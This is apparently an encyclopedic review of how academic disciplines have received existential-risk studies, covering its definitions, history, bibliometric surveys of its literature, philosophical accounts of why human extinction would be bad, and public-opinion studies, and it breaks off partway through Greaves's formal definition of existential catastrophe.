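# How Academic Disciplines Have Received Existential-Risk Studies

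## What existential-risk studies is and what academic acceptance means

Existential-risk studies is a field of research on events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and on lesser global disasters. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. Physicists, epidemiologists and geologists had studied several of these dangers for decades, largely separately. From about 2002, a small number of philosophers and scientists proposed to treat them as one class and to ask which most deserves attention and money. The name "existential-risk studies" came into use later, mainly since about 2020.

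Two of the field's founders, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), asked whether such a mixed collection of topics forms a subject at all. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early multi-author volume, they wondered whether their book made any more sense than one on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. They answered partly that a large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so work on one helps with the others. They also argued, on practical grounds, that money and attention are scarce, and that someone who studies a single danger cannot tell whether another is worse, or whether a precaution against the first makes the second more likely. This need for comparison gives moral philosophers and economists a place in the field alongside people who study volcanoes and viruses.

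### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local, or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

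The philosopher Toby Ord later gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential risk is one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord did not mean that only humans count. His definition leaves room for the value of other animals and of any species that might succeed ours.

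Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes existential risks as its most severe members. Bostrom and Cirkovic used the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. In their account, a disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not qualify and one that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would, but they set no exact threshold between the two.

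Pandemics can illustrate the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one. The 1918 influenza, which Bostrom and Cirkovic list among past global catastrophes, killed perhaps as many as 100 million people, but the world recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe. A different pandemic could leave a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never re-emerging. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, counts a case of this kind as existential even though the species survives. Permanence separates the two cases, so a death toll alone cannot determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

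Later authors have tried to define the wider category more precisely, with awkward results. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) report that a threshold of 10% of the world's population has become common shorthand since 2016, though they call it arbitrary. One group has since proposed 25%. The 1918 influenza killed 5.4% of the people then alive, on the highest estimate, so it is a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard but falls well short of the 10% threshold. Covid-19 falls even further short. The choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to learn from precedent, because many historical cases meet the looser one and hardly any meet the stricter one.

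The concept of existential risk is difficult to apply because judging that humanity has lost most of its potential requires a view of what that potential was and why it mattered. A biologist can establish that a species has died out without any such view. Greaves surveys the possible definitions and finds that those which reach beyond extinction mostly rest on a loss of value, of expected value or of potential. She adds that it is controversial whether early extinction would be enormously bad. Researchers who use the broad concept therefore tend to adopt a value judgement with it, which is one reason some disciplines have taken up the topic more easily than the vocabulary.

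### Expected value and longtermism

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 1% chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10,000 lives. By this measure, it is better than a programme certain to save 5,000.

Much of the argument for giving existential risk priority applies the same calculation to very large numbers. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that some 500 trillion people could still come to exist if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. If that figure is right, a policy that lowers the probability of imminent extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million future lives in expectation, five times the highest estimate of the deaths in 1918. Other authors in the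 field allow for settlement of other star systems and reach vastly larger numbers.

The multiplication depends on contestable assumptions. It counts a person who never comes to exist as a loss comparable to a death, which a moral philosopher may object to. It assumes that humanity, having escaped this one danger, survives for the whole ten million years. It also requires an estimate of a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an unprecedented event, which a risk analyst may be unwilling to make.

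Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its strong version holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's choices. The usual argument, which relies on numbers like Sagan's, is that if future people matter as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, then most of what is at stake in present decisions lies in the far future. Existential risk is the natural application because extinction would prevent all of those future people from existing.

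Concern about existential risk does not require longtermism. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six. Critics object that the estimate is subjective, but anyone who thought the risk was even a fraction of that would have ample reason to worry for people already alive.

### Three waves and four centres

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves", which differ in their definitions, values and methods. They place a long prehistory of novelists and worried scientists before these waves. Beard and Bronson (2023) cover this prehistory at more length in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and from 1957 the Pugwash Conferences kept scientists on the two sides of the Cold War in contact. Beard and Bronson still call the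 academic field "nascent" in 2023.

The first wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and was transhumanist. Transhumanists hope that technology will carry people beyond their present biological limits. Bostrom combined this hope with total utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent a vast and wonderful future. Researchers used a more ordinary method, tracing each danger from its cause to the catastrophe and looking for a step where it could be stopped. Beard and Torres judge that the wave's moral commitments limited its reach, since most academics and most of the public do not share them.

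The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or effort will do the most good. It expanded after 2009. Effective altruists rank causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and many of them concluded that the far future scored well on all three. The argument now rested on expected value and longtermism, and no one had to be a transhumanist to follow it. The movement's money also supported existing centres and helped to start new ones. When Beard and Torres wrote, they thought effective altruists with longtermist convictions still made up a large part of the field, perhaps a clear majority.

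The third wave is interdisciplinary. Researchers from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy joined the field and brought an interest in how failures spread through connected systems. In a 2018 paper, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge classified scenarios by which critical system fails, how the damage becomes global, and why nobody prevents or contains it. Ethical views also became more varied. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and policy researcher, argues that extinction is bad because of the harm to the people who would live through it. She also argues that the field has paid more attention to sudden, technological dangers than to slow, messy ones such as soil loss.

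Beard and Torres, who wrote this history, describe themselves as researchers in the field, and they assign some of Torres's own work to the third wave. They say that the waves were not cohesive groups, that individual scholars moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before it. The scheme is more useful for classifying arguments than for establishing a chronology.

Researchers in the field number the waves differently. Sundaram and Mani, who work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cite Beard and Torres but place Bostrom's work in the second wave, along with utilitarianism, transhumanism and effective altruism. That leaves the worried scientists of the nuclear age as the first wave, whereas Beard and Torres treat them as prehistory. The two versions agree about the interdisciplinary turn. Because "second wave" is ambiguous, the descriptive labels are safer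 than the numbers.

Four centres recur in this history. Bostrom established the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2005. The risk scholar Seth Baum founded a think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012, and its staff have written much of the interdisciplinary work. The philosopher Hilary Greaves set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2018 to use philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good. Both Oxford institutes have since closed.

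### Signs of acceptance

Private gifts and grants can pay for an institute, a report or a conference regardless of what the rest of the university thinks of the subject. Evidence of acceptance therefore has to come from decisions that the field and its donors do not control.

The most basic sign of academic acceptance is publication in journals that the field does not run, because their editors and referees have no stake in its success. The founding paper is weak evidence by this standard, because Bostrom published it in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had peer review but belonged to the same transhumanist circles as the argument. *Global Catastrophic Risks* is better evidence, since Oxford University Press published it and its 25 authors included established specialists from outside the field.

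Citations and criticism by outsiders show whether anyone reads the published work. Who the reader is matters as much as where the response appears. Baum (2009), reviewing *Global Catastrophic Risks* for *Risk Analysis*, warmly welcomed the book and saw the topic "emerging as its own field of study". The journal was well established in another discipline, but the reviewer, then in a geography department, founded a centre for the subject two years later. Hostile attention can be stronger evidence than this kind of welcome, because scholars rarely bother to refute work they consider unworthy of attention.

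A dedicated journal would show that the community is large enough to fill one, though researchers in the field would then be reviewing each other's papers. Sundaram and Mani found few if any such journals and note that much of the output circulates as reports, shared documents and internet forum posts. A degree is a bigger commitment for a university than a single optional course, since the university has to commit teachers for years and expect students to enrol. Permanent posts show that a department will keep the subject going after a grant runs out. Ordinary research funding, above all from national research councils, shows that proposals can compete successfully with those from older disciplines.

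None of these signs shows what outsiders have accepted. Members of a discipline can respond to the field in at least four ways. One is to adopt the topic and study global catastrophe with their own tools. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer and former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, did this in his chapter on extreme risks in the 2008 volume, where he argued that expected value is too narrow a measure to guide decisions about them.

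Adopting the framework also means accepting that these dangers form a single class, that permanent loss deserves special weight and, in many versions, that expected value should set priorities. Nathan Sears went part of the way in international relations by combining existential risk with security studies and treating humankind, rather than the state, as the thing to protect.

Researchers in other fields have worked on the same problem under other names. In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues published their model of nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight. They warned that human extinction was possible, almost twenty years before Bostrom defined existential risk. Historians of existential-risk studies count such work among the field's precursors, but it did not depend on the later concept, and climate scientists can continue it without reference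 to the field. A search for the field's terms would therefore miss much of this research, though including all of it would overstate the field's influence.

Finally, scholars may reject the framework. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom Beard and Torres quote, objects to the impersonal standpoint of effective altruism and asks why kindness, dignity and responsibility should have to be justified from it. This kind of objection challenges the reasoning longtermists use to rank extinction above other evils. It gives no reason to stop studying nuclear war or pandemics, and a discipline whose members share the objection may still study them.

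## Where the research is published and which disciplines it draws on

For the largest survey of the field's literature, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. They found 3,437 documents and kept 1,105 for review. Yearly output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, when only the work on pandemics increased, perhaps because researchers had turned to Covid-19.

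Searches of the two main commercial catalogues, Scopus and Web of Science, produce much smaller totals. For the years up to 2024, Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents in Scopus for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", compared with 244 and 76 in Web of Science. The OpenAlex total is probably so much larger because that search included full texts, where one passing mention is enough for a document to be counted. Sundaram and Mani call their analysis crude, since "existential risk" is also a common phrase for a threat to a company or an industry.

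They add that most of the Scopus documents for both terms come from the social sciences. Philosophers founded the field, but Scopus assigns subjects by journal, so a philosopher's paper in a social-science journal counts as social science.

Bostrom used a simpler count to argue that academics neglected the subject. He charted Scopus results from August 2012 for four search terms, including "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate", and found more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called a version of this complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", on the grounds that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists.

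A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), repeated the comparison on Google Scholar for work since 2018. A search for dung beetles returned 1,830 results, while "human extinction" returned 449, or 940 with the field's two main terms added. Adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts brought the risk total to 1,180. Excluding bare citations reduced the dung beetle results to 1,080, fewer than the risk search returned. The author then read a sample from each search and found that all the dung beetle papers were on topic, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk.

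The comparison with dung beetle research is a fair measure of work on extinction itself, but it misses much of the work on dangers that might cause extinction. Papers on those dangers often never mention extinction, while a paper on dung beetles can hardly avoid naming them. Bostrom acknowledged that a great deal of academic work bears on individual risks.

### How the papers group together

Jehn and colleagues grouped documents using bibliographic coupling, which measures how close two documents are by the references they share. They weighted these links by fractional counting, in which each shared reference's contribution is divided by the number of times it is cited in the whole dataset.

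If two papers share two references, one with 100 citations in the dataset and one with 4, the strength of their link is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Almost all of it comes from the less-cited reference. This makes sense because two papers that both cite Bostrom's 2002 article may have little else in common, whereas two that cite the same study of edible protein from microbes are probably about the same problem.

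Software then grouped closely linked documents into clusters. Jehn and colleagues discarded very small clusters and weakly linked documents, read the titles and abstracts in the rest, and voted to remove clusters on other subjects, such as the risk that an illness poses to a patient. Ten clusters remained. In the open review of the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), one referee considered the methods solid but noted that the clusters involved so much subjective judgement that a repeat of the study would be unlikely to produce exactly the same results.

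The rule for weak links excluded documents whose link strengths summed to less than two, and a single shared reference can add at most one to that total. It therefore excluded any paper by an economist or lawyer that cites Bostrom's definition but otherwise only the literature of economics or law, which matters for anyone studying reception.

Roughly half of the 3,437 documents had no connection to the main network. Most of these shared hardly any references with it, and for some OpenAlex had faulty or missing reference lists. Jehn and colleagues went through them by hand and found a book on existential risk in peace and conflict studies, an analysis of how lawyers should interpret the term, and several critiques of the field, including one by Schuster and Woods (2021). A discipline's considered response to the field is likely to be a work of this kind, so the clusters probably understate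 how much outsiders have engaged with it.

| Cluster | Main subjects | Use of the field's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, probability estimates, future generations | Central |
| Artificial intelligence | Dangers of advanced AI, near-term harms, ethics of digital minds | Central in most documents, usually meaning extinction |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, solar geoengineering | Mixed, and seldom defined |
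| Governance | International institutions, innovation, solar geoengineering | A small minority of documents develop them |
| Pandemics | History of epidemics, Covid-19, public health | Mostly a general label for serious danger |
| Transhumanism | Moral enhancement, longer lives | Central in some documents, absent from many |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive bias, risk perception, new technology | Mixed |
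| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a global catastrophe | Central |
| Risk management and mitigation | Connected crises, supply chains, infrastructure | Mixed |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, artificial life | Seldom explicit |

These clusters are not disciplines. Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, appears in two of them. Ord's *The Precipice*, a philosopher's book, is in the food-security cluster because of the works it cites.

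### Which disciplines took up the idea

The Foundations cluster, which contains Bostrom's early papers, shares the most references with the clusters on AI and climate change. Shared references show that two groups read the same work, but not which group borrowed from the other. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the overlap with AI arose because many early scholars of existential risk were especially interested in AI and cited work on it from the start.

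Jehn and colleagues say that the climate cluster mainly represents existential-risk researchers thinking about climate change, and much less climate researchers thinking about existential risk. The link is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance by a large and prestigious science than it first appears. Only two documents in the cluster discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. One includes threats to the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community or a nation as well as of humanity. The other sets temperature thresholds, classing warming above 3°C as catastrophic and above 5°C as something worse. Both use the term without relying on Bostrom's idea of lost potential.

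The food-security cluster draws much more directly on the founding texts. It began around 2015, when David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce after a catastrophe. Later papers examine food made by chemical synthesis, protein from microbes, and ways to get nutrition from leaves. This is applied science with testable results, very different from arguments about future generations. But a small group of researchers wrote most of it, and several of the most prolific work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation set up for this research. The cluster is therefore better evidence that existential-risk researchers learned from food science than that food scientists adopted their concerns.

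The other clusters overlap more with one another than with Foundations, and many of their documents use the field's terms only in passing. The pandemics cluster includes a history of face masks that starts with the Manchurian plague of 1910–1911. The papers on risk management include a study of whether vulnerability to climate change makes governments more likely to default on their debts. Both are relevant to the study of global catastrophe without depending on the idea of existential risk.

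Applied ethics is a clearer case of engagement, because scholars in the field have debated a claim about existential risk rather than just using the phrase in an introduction. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2010 that biologically enhancing people's moral behaviour, if it became feasible, could help reduce existential risk. Other authors then asked whether enhancement should target behaviour, emotions or dispositions, and whether it would have to be voluntary to avoid totalitarianism.

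AI accounts for about a quarter of the publications in a typical year, and essentially all the other clusters discuss it at least in part. Jehn and colleagues link this emphasis to the field's history. A second referee objected that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 volume only one chapter, and thought the focus came later, as researchers studied the subject more. In the published review, Jehn and colleagues concede that the 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing, but maintain that much of the early work under the field's own name gave AI major attention.

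That quarter also leaves out most technical research on making AI safe. Much of it appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not index. The share is therefore a better measure of how much academics write on the dangers of AI than of how many computer scientists work on them.

The field has no common journal. *Futures*, which specialises in futures studies, and *AI & Society*, which covers the social effects of AI, publish more of this work than most journals. But when Jehn and colleagues separated the results by cluster, *Futures* was a leading outlet only for Foundations, and *AI & Society* only for the clusters on AI and on reasoning and risk. Most of the work on food and pandemics appears in other journals.

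Jehn and colleagues would like a dedicated journal, though they acknowledge that an interdisciplinary field might do better to publish in journals run by others. Doing so at least puts the work before outside editors. But both of these journals welcome work from many disciplines, so publication in them is weak evidence that a leading economics or political science journal would accept the same paper.

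### Nuclear war and the limits of the search

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, despite its place in the field's prehistory. A few documents on the subject connect to the network, including a calculation that 100 warheads are enough for any single country to deter an attack. Most nuclear research does not connect. Jehn and colleagues attribute this to its age, since nuclear weapons were already a distinct subject of study in 1945 and researchers never needed a new name for it. Recent simulations of nuclear war's effects on climate and food supplies belong to that older tradition.

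Research on nuclear war is largely missing from the clusters, but not for lack of interest in the danger. Jehn and colleagues cite a search of the United Nations digital library by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is also largely missing, although scientists have studied both for decades. Newer dangers such as AI are more likely to appear, because fewer researchers were already writing about them under another name.

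The dataset also leaves out relevant work in economics. The Stern Review on climate change discussed human extinction, and Martin Weitzman wrote about catastrophic warming, but neither work is included. Researchers at the University of Helsinki study shocks to the global food supply large enough to count as global catastrophes, but their work is missing too. The search even missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed to feed people after a nuclear war, because the paper contained neither search phrase.

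A bibliography from Cambridge depends less on vocabulary. For *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues searched Scopus for many more phrases, including "doomsday", "end of the world" and "human survival". They also searched reference lists for the field's terms, which can find authors who cite the field without using its language. In the first ten months, 51 volunteers screened 10,001 abstracts. To count as relevant, a publication had to deal explicitly with a risk of global catastrophe, which the team took to mean at least about 10 million deaths, but it did not have to use any particular term.

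CSER, which runs the project, also used the volunteers' decisions to train a neural network to pick out relevant papers from new search results. A person then had to check the selected papers before adding them to the bibliography. CSER set up three versions of the model, designed to find 50%, 75% and 95% of the papers human readers would judge relevant. The versions that find more relevant papers also include more irrelevant ones.

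Even this bibliography covers only part of the relevant research. The CSER guidelines limit it to publications of general interest, partly because the literature on specific risks such as climate change is "too voluminous to catalogue". It would include a paper on the chance that an asteroid could kill everyone, but not one on the geological traces of a past impact. This boundary is reasonable for a reading list, but it leaves out much of the specialist work that estimates of the danger depend on. Jehn and colleagues report a similar growth trend in the bibliography and their own data, so the rise since 2010 is unlikely to come from stray uses of the phrase "existential risk".

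### Established but partly isolated

Jehn and colleagues conclude that research on these risks is "now firmly established as a research field" but "still partially isolated from other research communities", giving nuclear war as an example. The two findings are compatible, because researchers can publish steadily and cite one another without persuading neighboring disciplines.

The claim that the field is "firmly established" rests mainly on the number of documents and the range of topics. The evidence that the field has grown is strong, but the evidence that it has been accepted is weaker, because many of the documents mention its concepts only briefly and two of the clusters where those concepts are treated most seriously depend on a few prolific authors. About 60% of the publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom, and roughly three quarters of the authors are men.

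The verdict also comes from inside the field. Five of the review's nine authors work at CSER or ALLFED, and the study received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported much research of this kind. Sundaram co-wrote both this review and the one for the United Nations, so the two are not independent. However, the review appeared in *Earth System Dynamics*, a geoscience journal, and its first referee agreed that the subject can count as a subfield.

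Publication counts also lag behind changes in funding. A commenter who appears to be Jehn describes the paper as "a bit like a requiem to the field" beneath a summary of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. The commenter explains that much of the funding had moved to AI and that ALLFED was having to cut a large part of its programmes. The food-security research is especially exposed to such cuts because few people outside that small group of authors would be left to continue it.

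## How moral philosophers explain what would be bad about human extinction

Moral philosophers discussed human extinction long before research centres existed to study it, usually as part of a wider debate about duties to people who do not exist yet. Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. Knutzen has since developed this idea in *Unfinished Business*. The nuclear arms race made the question practical. In an essay on deterrence and future generations, McMahan (1986) examined the view that it would be better to be "red" than dead. Someone who held this view could favour a policy that lowered the risk of nuclear war but raised the risk of Soviet domination, as long as the second risk did not rise much more than the first fell. The comparison changes if the war would also prevent every later generation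 from existing.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best and extinction the worst, but Parfit was interested in how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. The difference in deaths between the first two outcomes is 99 times as large as that between the last two. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, but he thought the second was "very much" greater.

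Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The argument also assumes, though Parfit did not say so, that the surviving 1% would recover.

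The argument also needs a premise about value, and Parfit described two groups who could supply one. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost sum of happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world community, all of which probably have their highest achievements ahead of them. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics had the most room for progress, since few people had studied it systematically before about 1960. The second group's version of the argument does not depend on enormous future populations.

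According to Dancy's (2020) memoir for the British Academy, *Derek Parfit*, Parfit became one of the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time after the book appeared. The comparison therefore came from a central figure in moral philosophy, 21 years before Oxford had an institute for the subject. But Parfit admitted in the same book that he had not found a satisfactory theory of what people owe to future generations. Judging outcomes by total happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

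### Larger numbers and the doomsday argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the utilitarian version beyond the Earth. Advanced technology could support vast numbers of happy people in the reachable universe, so every year of delay in developing it means that vast numbers of people never live. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should still put safety far ahead of speed. If a spacefaring civilization would last a billion years at a constant size, a year's delay would lose one billionth of its value. Raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point would gain one hundredth of that value, enough to offset ten million years of delay. The paper appeared in *Utilitas*, a philosophy journal that specialises in utilitarianism and had no tie to the transhumanist circles that published Bostrom's first paper on existential risk.

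Even a utilitarian need not always regard extinction as bad. Da Silva (2015) points out in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the lost future. This is logically correct, but with numbers like Bostrom's, the gains would have to be far larger than anything people now alive could enjoy.

The philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* came out in 1996, is known for an argument about how likely extinction is, not whether it would be bad. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, credits the idea to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. If humanity spreads across the galaxy, perhaps one in 100,000 of all humans will have lived as early as people alive today. If humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all humans will have been their contemporaries. Being alive now is thus about 10,000 times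 more probable if the end is near. Someone who accepted this reasoning would go from a 1% belief in early extinction to about 99%. The argument assumes that people should treat their place in history as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, which critics dispute.

### People who would never exist

Much of the disagreement about what would be bad about extinction is over whether it is a loss when happy people never exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses the example of a third child whom she could have had but did not. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so even if the child would have been happy, not having it is not worse, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. But if the child would have lived in constant agony, most people would see that as a strong reason against having it. Together,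 these judgements form the procreation asymmetry, the view that a possible child's misery counts against creating it but its happiness does not count in favour.

Extinction raises the same question about everyone who would have lived later as the third child's case raises about one possible person. If their happiness gives no reason to create them, Parfit's utilitarian argument fails. And if their misery still counts against creating them, a future with even a few miserable lives looks worse than no future. Antinatalists, who oppose having children, go further. As Roberts describes their position, extinction would be obligatory even if all those later people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

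Person-affecting views also have trouble explaining ordinary duties to future people. A choice of energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born. If the policy causes a disaster centuries later, the victims would never have existed without the policy, so it was not worse for them. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem and said it would be best to conceal it from the officials who decide on nuclear energy. He concluded that the objection to such a policy could not be that it harms particular people.

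### Accounts that do not add up future happiness

Owen Clifton of Queen's University, writing in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025, says the utilitarian explanation of why extinction would be bad is still the dominant one. He reports the common objection that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create happy people. He also objects that a large dystopia might contain more total happiness than a small utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Several philosophers have tried to explain why extinction would be bad, or to deny that it would be, without adding up happiness.

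Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, denies that the date of extinction matters from an impersonal standpoint. He argues that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and that even if it is good that the species exists, it does not follow that the world is better the longer the species lasts. Lenman allows that the date matters to particular generations, whose members want successors and would suffer from having none. A utilitarian would reply that more good lives are better than fewer.

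Samuel Scheffler developed the idea about successors much further in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asked readers to imagine living a full life knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their death, or that everyone had become infertile. Nobody would die early in the infertile world, yet he thought that much of what people do, from cancer research to writing history, would come to seem pointless. If so, the value of present activities depends on other people living later, even if they are strangers. The claim concerns human psychology as well as value, and someone who lives mainly for immediate pleasures or present company may not share the reaction.

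Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value, as with a species or a language, is to preserve it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups this with other views that people should conserve valuable things that already exist. Frick can therefore accept that nobody has a reason to create a happy child for the child's own sake and still hold that humanity should continue. His account is harder to defend if the survivors would be miserable, since the value of the species would then conflict with the welfare of its members.

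Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, also in 2017, approached the question through contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only on their own behalf. She considered four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it prevents people from being born, it ends rational life and civilization, it brings pain or death to existing people, and it causes them psychological trauma. She concluded that only the last two count, because people who never exist have no complaint and civilization is not an individual who could object.

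Both papers appeared in a special issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* on ethics and future generations. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), of CSER at Cambridge, replied that nothing in either theory rules out a claim to be brought into existence. Existential-risk researchers were answering philosophers using the philosophers' own theories, although their reply requires that someone who never exists can in some sense be wronged.

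The accounts differ most over painless extinction, in which people freely stop having children and live out their normal lives. They also differ over how much to spend on preventing extinction. If one programme lowered the probability of Parfit's 99% war by one percentage point and a second did the same for the 100% war, they would save 79.2 million and 80 million lives respectively, in expectation, among the eight billion people now alive. Someone who counts only those lives should pay about 1% more for the second programme. Someone who also counts Sagan's 500 trillion future people should pay more than 60,000 times as much for it, provided that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. The table applies this comparison to each account.

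| Account | Painless extinction | Extra spending to prevent the 100% war |
|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | Enormously bad | Tens of thousands of times more, on Sagan's figure |
| Science, art and justice | Very bad, because the highest achievements never come | Much more, with no fixed multiple |
| Lenman | Not bad impersonally, though a last generation may miss having successors | None on impersonal grounds |
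| Scheffler | Bad for people whose projects need successors | More, limited by what those projects are worth |
| Frick | Bad, because something of final value ends | More, but not in proportion to future numbers |
| Finneron-Burns | Wrongs nobody if it causes no trauma | About 1%, for the additional deaths |

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare the three outcomes. They replaced his nuclear wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the share of people killed in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two gaps between outcomes was larger. In the British sample of 1,251 people, only 23% of those who saw the plain version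 chose the gap between 80% and 100%. The researchers also gave altered versions to other participants and repeated the test with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | UK: gap between 80% and 100% is larger | US: gap between 80% and 100% is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
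| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except sterility in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. But half of the British participants did not share Parfit's conclusion even after a reminder that humanity could have a long future and that survivors could recover, which are the factual premises of his argument. In a smaller test with Oxford students, 37% agreed with Parfit in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one. The field's supporters accept his conclusion, which philosophers dispute, much more often than the public does. Among people who had made existential risk their main cause, 24 of 28 agreed with him without any prompting.

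In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) returned to a simpler question from the 2019 paper, whether extinction would be bad at all. In 2019, 78% of Americans said it would be. When "neither good nor bad" was added as an option, 66% to 69% said so in two new American samples, and 70% in a Chinese one. The study did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100% of people dying. Americans ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A short course in expected-value reasoning did not change these priorities, so unfamiliarity with the calculation is probably not the main reason people decline to act on it.

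### Revising the definition of existential catastrophe

Philosophers have also examined the field's central term. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Greaves, appeared in 2024 in The Monist, a philosophy journal founded in 1888. Each issue of the journal has a theme, in this case existential risk, and some papers are commissioned. In the same issue, Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* discusses what would have to disappear for humanity to count as extinct. Some of the contributors came from the field itself. CSER lists one of its researchers and one former member among them, and Greaves had founded the Global Priorities Institute.

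Greaves objects to definitions based on lost potential, such as Ord's. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future remains possible, yet the takeover is plainly the kind of event the term should cover. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. In simplified form, an event C qualifies if

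E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

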